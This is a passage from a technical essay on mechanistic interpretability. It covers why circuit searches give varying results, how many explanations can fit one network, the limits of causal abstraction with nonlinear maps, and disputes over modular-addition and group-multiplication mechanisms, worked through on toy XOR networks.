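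Part of the variation comes from how the search estimates importance. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the change in each small step by the gradient at that step, and add the results. Suppose a value rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, while the gradient is 4 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives 1 × 2 = 2, but the new method gives 4 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4, the actual effect. On new prompts drawn from the same templates, the new method's circuits were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, but circuits still differed between templates.

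Wu and colleagues infer that the models use redundant algorithms for one task and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. The low overlap alone does not show this, since circuits for rare and common words also differed but mostly worked on each other's inputs. They do report one failed transfer, in which a circuit that should have promoted plural verbs promoted singular ones on another prompt. Testing transfer systematically across templates would show whether such failures are typical.

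They also examined the sparse models of Gao and colleagues, where one might expect templates to share a circuit. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did the circuits for different tasks, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the models had merged their algorithms.

### A procedure for comparing circuits

1. Repeat the search with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the sample of prompts and any arbitrary order of components. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Edges that appear in most runs are a better estimate of the stable circuit than those that appear in all of them. Then change the ablation, the score and the threshold one at a time, and compare circuits of the same size. Differences that appear only at this stage come from the standards,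 not from search noise.

2. Score every circuit at edge level, with the rest of the network ablated in the same way. Report the accuracy of the circuit, the accuracy of the network without it, and the overlap expected between random circuits of the same size. Source-level accuracy can be added as an upper bound.

3. Swap the circuits across conditions. Each circuit should run on the inputs used to find the others, and the edges specific to one condition should be added to the shared core and tested on all conditions. When comparing individual answers, report kappa as well as raw agreement, and use repeated searches as the reference. If the circuits transfer, ablate them separately and together in the intact model before claiming that it has several routes.

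4. Include a case with a known difference, such as a model trained to follow two rules, and confirm by direct ablation that the rules use different components. If the procedure finds no difference there, its failure to find one elsewhere is not evidence that the circuits are interchangeable. The known difference should be about as subtle as the one under study, because a test that separates copying from a memorised table may still miss two similar ways of copying.

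## Counting the explanations that pass every test

Even when every search returns the same circuit, researchers can disagree about what its parts compute. This is a case of explanatory underdetermination.

### Four readings of one neuron

In the textbook XOR network, h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four binary inputs. A researcher could read these values in four ways: as a count of how many inputs are 1, as OR (1 and 2 are both true), as XOR (only 1 is true) or as AND (only 2 is true). The second neuron, h2, is 1 only on (1, 1), so it represents AND under all four readings of h1.

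Reading h1 as AND fails. Both neurons would then be false on (0, 0) and (0, 1), but the network outputs 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, so no rule can compute the output from the neurons' truth values. For each of the other three readings, some rule gives the right output on all four inputs.

Interchange interventions narrow the choice further. Each one runs the network on one of the four inputs but sets h1 to the value it takes on any of the four, which gives 16 possible swaps. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Some swaps produce outputs that the network never normally produces, such as −1 and 2, so the researcher must decide whether to read them as true or false. The table uses two rules, "positive is true" and "odd is true", which agree on the ordinary outputs 0 and 1.

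| Reading of h1 | Rest of the algorithm | Correct swaps if positive is true | Correct swaps if odd is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | h1 and not h2 | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| XOR | copy h1 | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Count | h1 − 2·h2 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| AND | none possible | – | – |

The choice between OR and XOR therefore depends on how the researcher translates the output. XOR succeeds under the second rule because subtracting 2·h2 never changes whether h1 is odd.

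The count passes under both rules and is the only reading that predicts the output values. When h2 is 0, setting h1 to 1 gives an output of 1 and setting it to 2 gives an output of 2, a difference the OR reading doesn't capture. This doesn't settle whether OR and the count really conflict.

### Enumerating the explanations of small networks

Méloux and colleagues measured how common such ambiguity is. They trained small networks on Boolean functions such as XOR. Then, for two strategies that interpretability researchers use, they enumerated the candidate explanations instead of searching for a single good one.

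In the first strategy, "where-then-what", the researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interprets its neurons. In the enumeration, a subgraph counts as a perfect circuit if it computes the function without error. Each interpretation of the circuit must be consistent, meaning that the algorithm's values match the network's translated values at every step.

In the second strategy, "what-then-where", the researcher first writes down candidate algorithms, such as "OR, and not AND" or "x without y, or y without x", then looks for groups of neurons that could encode their variables. The researcher tests each mapping between variables and neurons with interchange interventions. A mapping is perfect if its interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%, and minimal if it includes no unnecessary neurons.

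In an XOR network larger than the textbook one, the first strategy yielded 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The second yielded 159 perfect minimal mappings. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in their location in the network, so one network can have a great many.

The counts rise steeply with width. Between the narrowest and widest networks they tested, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several functions at once lowered the counts, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. They found 3,209 circuits in a network trained on images of handwritten digits.

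No one can enumerate all the subgraphs of a language model. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues found varied circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which they take as a sign that the problem extends beyond toy networks. Chen and colleagues found circuits with little overlap in GPT-2 small, which also suggests that it does.

### What inflates the counts

A large count does not necessarily mean that there are many different algorithms. For example, the XOR network with two full-strength copies of the second neuron, output = relu(h1 − 2·h2 − 2·h3), has nine edges and so 512 subgraphs. Either copy is enough to compute XOR. If removed edges carry zero, exactly 15 of the subgraphs compute it. Each contains all three edges of h1 and all three edges of at least one copy, while the other copy's edges can be present or absent in any combination.

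Thirteen of the 15 circuits contain a smaller one that also works. The remaining two, h1 with h2 and h1 with h3, differ because of functional redundancy. Both carry out "OR, and not AND", so the 15 circuits are not evidence of different algorithms.

Removing superfluous parts one at a time may not eliminate nested circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a toy network that combines the outputs of five components by XOR. The second and third components cancel each other, as do the fourth and fifth. The first component therefore works alone, with either pair, or with both pairs. If a circuit includes a pair, removing only one member breaks the cancellation, so both members look necessary.

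For this reason, the paper distinguishes four standards of minimality. The weakest requires only that a circuit have at least one essential component. The second requires that no single component can be removed without breaking the circuit, and the third extends this to groups of components. The strictest requires that no other working circuit have fewer components.

Counts of minimal mappings avoid this problem but can still count the same algorithm more than once, in different places. Suppose the two copies of h2 in the XOR network instead have output weights of −1 each, and the output has no ReLU. A researcher could place AND in the first copy, the second or both. If positive outputs count as true and each test swaps only one variable, all three placements pass every test.

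Swapping both variables at once rules out two of them. Suppose the network runs on (1, 1), but h1 and the first copy are set to their values on (0, 1), which are 1 and 0. The algorithm then has OR true and AND false, so it predicts "true". But the second copy still equals 1, so the network's output is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, which counts as false. Placing AND in both copies passes this test too. Some of the apparent freedom in location therefore came from using too few interventions.

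*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even when the network and algorithm are fixed, the mapping between them is not unique.

Relabelling can also inflate a count. If OR and its negation count as different readings of a neuron, each neuron doubles the number of readings without adding a new explanation. The textbook network has eight consistent ways to give both h1 and h2 a true-or-false meaning, but only two if swapping "true" and "false" does not count as a difference. One of the two is the XOR reading, which the interchange test rejects when positive outputs count as true. The average of 535.8 readings per circuit may include others that would fail such a test,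 because consistency on ordinary inputs is a weaker standard than passing interventions.

None of this removes the disagreement entirely. The textbook network has six edges, and only one of its 64 subgraphs computes XOR, so it has no nested circuits, redundancy or second location. Yet h1 still has more than one acceptable interpretation. In the larger networks, Méloux and colleagues also found several different algorithms that each fitted the same network perfectly, as well as single algorithms that fitted in several places.

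### Mappings without restrictions

The second strategy relies on *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. An algorithm abstracts a network if there is a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's under which interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

In the strictest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually allow an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish its computation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the map by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after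 swaps match the algorithm's predictions. The map is usually a rotation, which is linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
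- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof in effect builds a lookup table. Because each input has its own activations, the alignment map can give each input a code in which every coordinate alone identifies that input. Swapping coordinates between the codes of two inputs then creates a mixed code that no ordinary input has. The map can convert this mixed code back into any activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires.

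In the XOR network, this can make a rejected explanation pass. If positive outputs count as true, reading h1 as XOR correctly predicts only 11 of the 16 swaps. The hidden layer has three states, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). We can encode them as (a, a), (b, b) and (c, c), where a, b and c are different numbers, and use the first coordinate to represent XOR, with b as true. Swapping first coordinates creates six mixed codes. The map can turn the two that begin with b back into hidden values of (3, 0) and (4, 0), which give positive outputs. It can turn the other four into (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3) and (0, 4), which give negative outputs. The XOR reading now predicts all 16 swaps, but only because we chose the map to give the right answers.

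An algorithm can still be ruled out when a network violates one of the assumptions. The textbook network violates the second, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. No mapping, however complicated, can find the variable "x without y" in that layer, because the variable differs between these two inputs and the layer's values do not. This rules out the algorithm "x without y, or y without x" if its variables must be in the hidden layer. Sutter and colleagues argue that the second assumption is realistic for transformers, and prove that it almost surely holds at random starting weights if rounding is ignored.

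### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

Gradient descent may not find such maps, even though a theorem proves they exist. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared linear maps with flexible nonlinear ones, which they implemented as invertible neural networks.

In the first task, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether (x1 = x2) has the same truth value as (x3 = x4). One candidate algorithm computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. With linear maps, the interchange-intervention accuracy for this algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that that layer no longer encoded the two equalities. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy.

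One algorithm, which stores the first vector unchanged and computes everything else at the end, did not fit. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. Additional experiments suggested that the layers contained the necessary information but the nonlinear map was too small to use it. The maps that researchers can train are therefore less permissive than those in the theorem.

The second task was indirect object identification, the two-name task from the GPT-2 studies. The candidate algorithm chooses the answer using one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task, but nonlinear maps could still align the algorithm with them. For models with random weights, the accuracy was 100% at every size. These models don't satisfy the theorem's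 last assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases that the theorem doesn't cover.

They also tested the largest model at different stages of training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most complex map fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn the intuition that this favours linear maps into a formal argument. They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow nonlinear maps have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

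### Restricting the mapping

A better test of linear maps uses networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues chose a task that two different algorithms can solve. Let P, Q and R stand for three equalities between pairs of vectors. The first algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", then joins them with "or". The second computes "P or R" and Q, then joins them with "and". The two algorithms always give the same result, but their intermediate variables differ.

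They trained one network to carry the first algorithm's variables in its second layer and another to carry the second's. These are the approximate accuracies when they then searched for each algorithm in that layer with a linear map:

| Algorithm built into the network | Accuracy for that algorithm | Accuracy for the other |
|---|---|---|
| "P and Q" or "Q and R" | 100% | 75% |
| Q and "P or R" | 100% | 65% |

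Linear maps therefore identified the right algorithm in both networks. With nonlinear maps, the differences almost vanished. However, both networks had been trained to store the variables in particular neurons, which suits a linear map, so the result does not show that linear maps would find an algorithm that a network had learned to represent differently.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols develop clearly nonlinear representations. It says that no example was known at the time of a pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation carried a causal variable. It also notes that some neuroscientists consider linear mappings too permissive, while others consider them too restrictive.

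Linear maps can be too permissive in language models as well. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes mappings that join two unrelated directions in a layer, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. Suppose g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one but doesn't affect the verb, while n makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. A linear map can use the coordinates g and n − g. For a sentence with a masculine singular subject, g and n are both −1, so n − g is 0. Swapping in g = 1 from a sentence with a feminine subject, while keeping n − g at 0, changes n to 1 and makes the verb plural, as if gender controlled number.

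They trained a map that produced this effect in Pythia-1B, although no one would propose the rule as an explanation of English. A second case is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. A search using only rotations did not find such a variable. A search using a slightly more flexible map, which also applies a general linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates, found one that passed the interchange test with high accuracy.

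However, removing those two dimensions barely affected the model's accuracy on the additions, which fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Other components could have compensated for the loss, so Sutter and colleagues treat this as strong evidence but not proof that the variable was spurious. The model may still represent the carry in a nonlinear form.

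As a second check, they moved the activations around in the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each point. In both spurious cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For real subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their normal outputs. Restricting maps to rotations reduces the risk of spurious fits but does not eliminate it, because a version of their existence theorem also covers rotations under stricter conditions.

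### Testing on new inputs

A lookup table should fail on entries it does not contain. In the main experiments with names, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps no longer fitted the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still reached 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

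This is the clearest evidence for any of the remedies, because it separates a model that has learned the task from one that has not. But it does not show that the trained model uses this algorithm, since a rival algorithm might also generalise to new names.

For Boolean functions, the remedy is harder to apply. XOR has only four inputs, and a perfect circuit is already right on all of them. A researcher could test inputs other than 0 and 1, but XOR is not defined for them, so this test makes sense only if the explanation is meant to cover the network's whole function. At x = 0.3 and y = 0.2, the textbook network outputs 0.5. This fits the count if one extends it to a sum, but the OR reading would need a new rule for what 0.5 means.

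### Sparsity and complete explanations

Preferring the smallest explanation rules out circuits that contain a smaller passing circuit, but it often leaves ties. In the network with two full-strength copies, both minimal circuits have six edges. The 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found were already minimal.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, trained small networks on Boolean tasks with different architectures and training methods, partly to test whether training for sparsity leaves fewer competing explanations. Two methods meant to encourage sparsity, L1 regularisation (penalising the absolute size of the weights) and orthogonalization, correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit. Wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, in line with the results of Méloux and colleagues.

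The same paper found that simpler tasks led to a single causal pathway with more redundant circuits. A network can therefore have more circuits while still relying on one pathway, which is another reason not to treat the number of circuits as the number of mechanisms.

Another possible standard requires an explanation to account for every component that affects the output. In the XOR network with two half-strength copies, this rules out explanations that place AND in only one copy. The proof about unrestricted maps would also fail, because it needs a spare coordinate in every layer to store information that the algorithm's variables leave out.

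But a complete explanation can be trivial. A researcher could assign both hidden neurons of the XOR network to a single variable called "XOR". Swapping in the whole hidden layer from another input always gives that input's output, so this explanation passes all 16 tests without revealing how the network computes XOR. Explanations would therefore have to meet a required level of detail as well as cover every component. Even these two requirements would not rule out either OR or the count, because both explanations give h1 and h2 separate roles.

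*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers can make claims without first finding a unique explanation if they state which hypotheses their evidence cannot distinguish and draw only conclusions that hold for all of them. For instance, ablating a circuit supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts, but not yet the claim that the behaviour has a unique location.

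In the XOR network, the explanations of h1 as OR and as a count both pass every swap if positive outputs are treated as true. In both explanations, h2 detects the input (1, 1), and a positive h1 makes the output true unless h2 is 1. A researcher can claim this much without deciding whether h1 represents OR or a count.

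## Deciding whether two explanations are rivals

Two explanations of how a network works are rivals only if they cannot both be true of the same network. Explanations can differ without being rivals. They may describe different networks, express the same claims in different notation, or answer different questions. Explanatory underdetermination occurs when rivals pass every accepted test equally well.

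The XOR network has an example of each relation:

| Relation | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different networks | The accounts describe different trained weights | The textbook network's output depends on x + y, while some trained XOR networks' outputs depend on y − x |
| Notational variants | Each account translates into the other without loss | h2 represents AND, with 1 as true; h2 represents "not AND", with 1 as false |
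| Different questions or levels | Both accounts can be true, and one may follow from the other | h1 counts the inputs that are 1; h1 represents OR |
| Conflict | The accounts cannot both be true of the same step in the same network | h1 represents OR; h1 represents XOR, with positive outputs counting as true in both cases |

The count and OR readings of h1 are not rivals, because OR follows from the count: it is true whenever the count is above zero. They are not notational variants either, since the count can't be worked out from OR. The OR and XOR readings conflict, but once the researcher has decided how to read the output, they can use the swaps to tell which reading is wrong.

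### Underdetermination in the philosophy of science

The philosopher Kyle Stanford distinguishes holist from contrastive underdetermination. The holist form goes back to Pierre Duhem, who argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that physicists never test a hypothesis in isolation, because each prediction also relies on other theories and on assumptions about the instruments. A failed prediction therefore doesn't show which of these is wrong. W. V. Quine extended this argument to all knowledge in 1951. For example, when the OR reading of h1 fails some swaps because odd outputs count as true, a researcher can give up either the reading or the rule for translating the output.

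In contrastive underdetermination, the same evidence supports rival theories equally well. Quine considered an extreme case, in which two theories conflict but agree on every possible observation. Stanford worries more about rivals that nobody has thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of the alternative that later replaced it. By the same reasoning, if we know of no rival to an explanation of a network, that is weak evidence that none exists.

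One reply is that two theories with the same observable consequences are one theory in two notations. Quine gave the example of swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. The new text seems to contradict the old one, but swapping the words back recovers the original theory. John Norton has argued that if a short proof can show that two theories agree on all observations, they are probably similar enough to be variants of one theory.

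Classical mechanics is a disputed case. For a particle with mass m, position q, velocity v and potential energy V(q), the Lagrangian formulation uses position and velocity:

L = ½mv² − V(q), with d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q

The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum, p:

H = p²/(2m) + V(q), with dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics both give Newton's law, in which mass times acceleration equals the force, −dV/dq. Setting p = mv and H = pv − L translates one into the other, so many physicists treat them as one theory. Jill North argued in 2009 that they are not equivalent, because the Hamiltonian formulation attributes less structure to the world. Erik Curiel later argued that classical systems are Lagrangian and not Hamiltonian. Thomas Barrett argues that the answer depends on which mathematical structures count as part of each theory. The translation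 fails for some Lagrangians. If L = v − V(q), for example, the momentum is always 1 and does not determine the velocity.

To decide whether two explanations of a network are notational variants, a researcher must say which parts of each are meant to describe the network. For example, two accounts of an attention head may give it query vectors that differ by an invertible matrix, which a change to the keys cancels. Both accounts then give the same attention scores, so they agree if they are only about those scores.

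Explanatory pluralists hold that one phenomenon can have several correct explanations, because people ask different questions about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a similar view of neural networks. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. They also say that which explanation is best depends on its purpose, since someone who wants a safety guarantee needs more precision than someone who wants to roughly steer a model.

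Some explanations are still incompatible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. Two algorithms with the same outputs can both be behaviourally faithful, but if they disagree about what one layer computes, at the same level of detail, at most one is explanatorily faithful.

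### Clock and pizza networks

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned this task and concluded that it places numbers on circles and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this the clock algorithm and described an alternative, the pizza algorithm, in a similar transformer.

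Both algorithms represent a number a by the point (cos wa, sin wa). With a modulus of 59, w = 2πk/59, where the whole number k is the frequency. The clock multiplies coordinates to add the angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. The score for a candidate answer c is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two points:

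midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of this line depends only on the sum. A network can identify the line with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons, by using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two positions. This lies about 0.26 of the radius from the centre, on the line through 15° and 195°, which corresponds to the answer 1. The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because the midpoint is then at the centre whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 have the same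 midpoint as 2 and 8, but their sums are 8 and 10.

The two algorithms predict different measurements, so Zhong and colleagues could test which one a network uses. They compared a transformer with ordinary attention with one whose attention was constant:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
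| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

*Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a score with respect to the two input vectors. The pizza algorithm adds the vectors first, so the gradients are equal, whereas the clock algorithm multiplies them, so the gradients generally differ. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation among all pairs. A low value means the score depends mainly on the distance between the inputs, as the extra factor in the pizza formula implies.

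The constant-attention network fits the pizza algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With one circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8%. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

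Across networks trained with intermediate amounts of attention, the measurements changed sharply from pizza values to clock values as attention increased. The change required more attention in wider networks. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, and others use neither, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

As originally presented, the two explanations are not rivals. Each describes a different trained network, and the measurements indicate which one applies.

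### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

The abstract algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in the network acts like a divisor and narrows down the answer. One frequency is not enough in practice because the best wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With a modulus of 59, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score cos(2π/59), or about 0.994.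 Using several frequencies helps because each one places different numbers next to each other on a circle, so a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores worse at others.

McCracken and colleagues prove that random frequencies will probably give the correct answer a clear lead if their number is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. In their experiments, the number of frequencies that networks learned grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. When they replaced neurons with fitted sine waves, accuracy stayed at 100% under many training settings.

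Any two correct algorithms for modular addition are alike at a high enough level of abstraction, since both compute a + b. A shared description is informative only if it rules out some networks. This one rules out networks with one hidden layer and no learned input vectors, which use about half as many frequencies as the modulus (29 for a modulus of 59) rather than a handful. But it does not show that the clock and the pizza have the same intermediate steps. McCracken and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to researchers comparing models at different levels of abstraction.

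An overlapping team later made a stronger claim, which does conflict with the earlier account. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. They reanalysed the network that Zhong and colleagues had released as an example of the clock.

If a network that adds numbers modulo 59 uses the clock algorithm, its attention layer should send all pairs with the same sum to the same point. The 3,481 possible pairs would form only 59 points on a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked just after the attention layer, at the inputs to neurons that share a frequency. In both the clock network and the pizza network, the pairs filled a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. Circles did appear in later layers of deeper networks.

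They explain the disc with a formula for each neuron's input:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal, this can be rewritten as

(cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ

The neuron then depends only on the sum of the two points, which is twice their midpoint. If φ and ψ vary independently, a group of neurons keeps the two points separate, and the pairs form a torus in four-dimensional space. The team trained 703 networks of each of four types. In both types of transformer, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were equal or close, which indicates that φ and ψ are similar. In networks that received the two input vectors side by side, without attention, the pairs formed a torus.

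The formula rules out the clock by assumption, because cos(w(a + b)) is not the sum of a function of a and a function of b. The case against the clock therefore rests on how well the formula fits trained neurons and on the disc in the released network. The disc alone does not explain why the two released networks have such different gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. The networks could start from the same shape and then process it differently. More measurements on the released networks could settle this conflict, so it is not a case of underdetermination.

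### Differences among 3,400 recurrent networks

Whether two networks count as different also depends on what a researcher compares. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks involving memory, pattern generation or tracking a position. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and passes its hidden values on to the next step. Huang and Rajan use "solution degeneracy" to mean variation among separately trained networks that perform a task equally well.

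They measured this variation in three ways. For behaviour, they tested the networks on sequences twice as long as those used in training. For activity, they compared how the hidden values change over time. For weights, they measured the distance between the networks' recurrent weight matrices after allowing for the order of the neurons. The table shows how four factors affected the similarity of the networks:

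| Increase in | Behaviour on longer sequences | Activity | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | More similar | More similar | Less similar |
| Feature learning | Less similar | More similar | Less similar |
| Network width | More similar | More similar | More similar |
| Penalties for dense or high-rank weights | More similar | More similar | More similar |

In feature learning, a network changes its internal features during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Wider networks usually do less of it, so Huang and Rajan held its strength constant when they varied the width. They suggest that strong feature learning fits networks so closely to the training task that the networks become sensitive to changes in the inputs. This could explain why networks with more similar activity behaved less similarly on longer sequences.

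The weight measure may exaggerate the differences between networks because it accounts for reordered neurons but not for sign flips, which also leave the function of these tanh networks unchanged.

If two researchers study different ones of these networks and find different mechanisms, both may be right. Their explanations would be rivals only if the researchers swapped networks and found that each explanation also seemed to fit the other network.

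### Representations or cosets in group multiplication

A dispute about group multiplication came closer to underdetermination. This task generalises modular addition to other operations, such as combining permutations of five items. There are 120 such permutations, and the product στ means applying τ first and then σ.

In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks with one hidden layer solve this task with representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation such that ρ(σ)ρ(τ) = ρ(στ). In their account, the hidden layer multiplies the two matrices, and the score for a candidate answer c is

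trace(ρ(σ)·ρ(τ)·ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is highest here when c = στ, because the three matrices then multiply to the identity matrix.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for permutations of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the networks use cosets, which divide the permutations into classes of equal size. One class contains every permutation that sends item 5 to place 1.

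In one of their examples, a neuron adds two numbers. The first depends only on which item σ sends to 1, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for items 1 to 5. The second depends only on where τ sends 5, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places 1 to 5. The numbers cancel exactly when τ sends 5 to the item that σ then sends to 1, which means that στ sends 5 to 1. If the total isn't zero, στ doesn't send 5 to 1. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the opposite signs to detect those cases. Checking all 25 combinations of an item and a place identifies the product.

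The two accounts overlap more than their descriptions suggest. A permutation matrix is a table of zeros and ones that shows where a permutation sends each item, and these matrices form a representation. Any number that depends only on where τ sends 5 is a weighted sum of entries in τ's permutation matrix. Evidence that a network stores entries of representation matrices is therefore compatible with both accounts. The accounts differ on whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices or checks for matches.

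The coset account also predicts, more specifically, that each of the two numbers a neuron adds is constant on each coset. Stander and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance within cosets by the total variance. They found that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to the cosets of some subgroup.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe the dispute as two apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. They credit this observation to a 2024 study by Wilson Wu and colleagues, who re-examined the networks with a stricter test called a compact proof. In this test, the researcher turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a high minimum with much less computation than testing every input (120² = 14,400 pairs for permutations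 of five items).

Wilson Wu and colleagues could not prove a useful minimum accuracy for the networks from either of the earlier explanations. They then found more structure in the networks, including approximate equivariance, meaning that multiplying an input by a permutation shifts the scores to the correspondingly multiplied answers. Using this structure, they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five items. This took about a third as long as exhaustive testing.

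The test showed that both earlier explanations were incomplete, and the new one includes parts of each. It did not show that either was entirely false, since a true explanation can leave out details that a proof needs. It also did not establish how the networks without such a guarantee work. The earlier explanations seemed equally well supported partly because the standards of evidence were too weak to reveal what was missing.

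When no such test is available, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend comparing explanations by qualities that philosophers of science associate with true theories. They give most weight to simplicity, success on data that was not available when the researcher proposed the explanation, and being "hard to vary". An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. They acknowledge that interpretability researchers have not agreed on how to measure simplicity. Compact proofs are also not yet practical for much larger models.

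### Whether prediction and control are enough

Some researchers think that interpretability does not need unique explanations. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version that Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which researchers judge their work by its success on measurable tasks chosen to serve a practical goal, such as making a model safer. If two incompatible explanations both let an engineer predict and control the model, the engineer may not need to choose between them.

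A dispute about interventions on directions in a network's activity shows where this can go wrong. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described what they called an interpretability illusion, which a network with three hidden neurons can illustrate:

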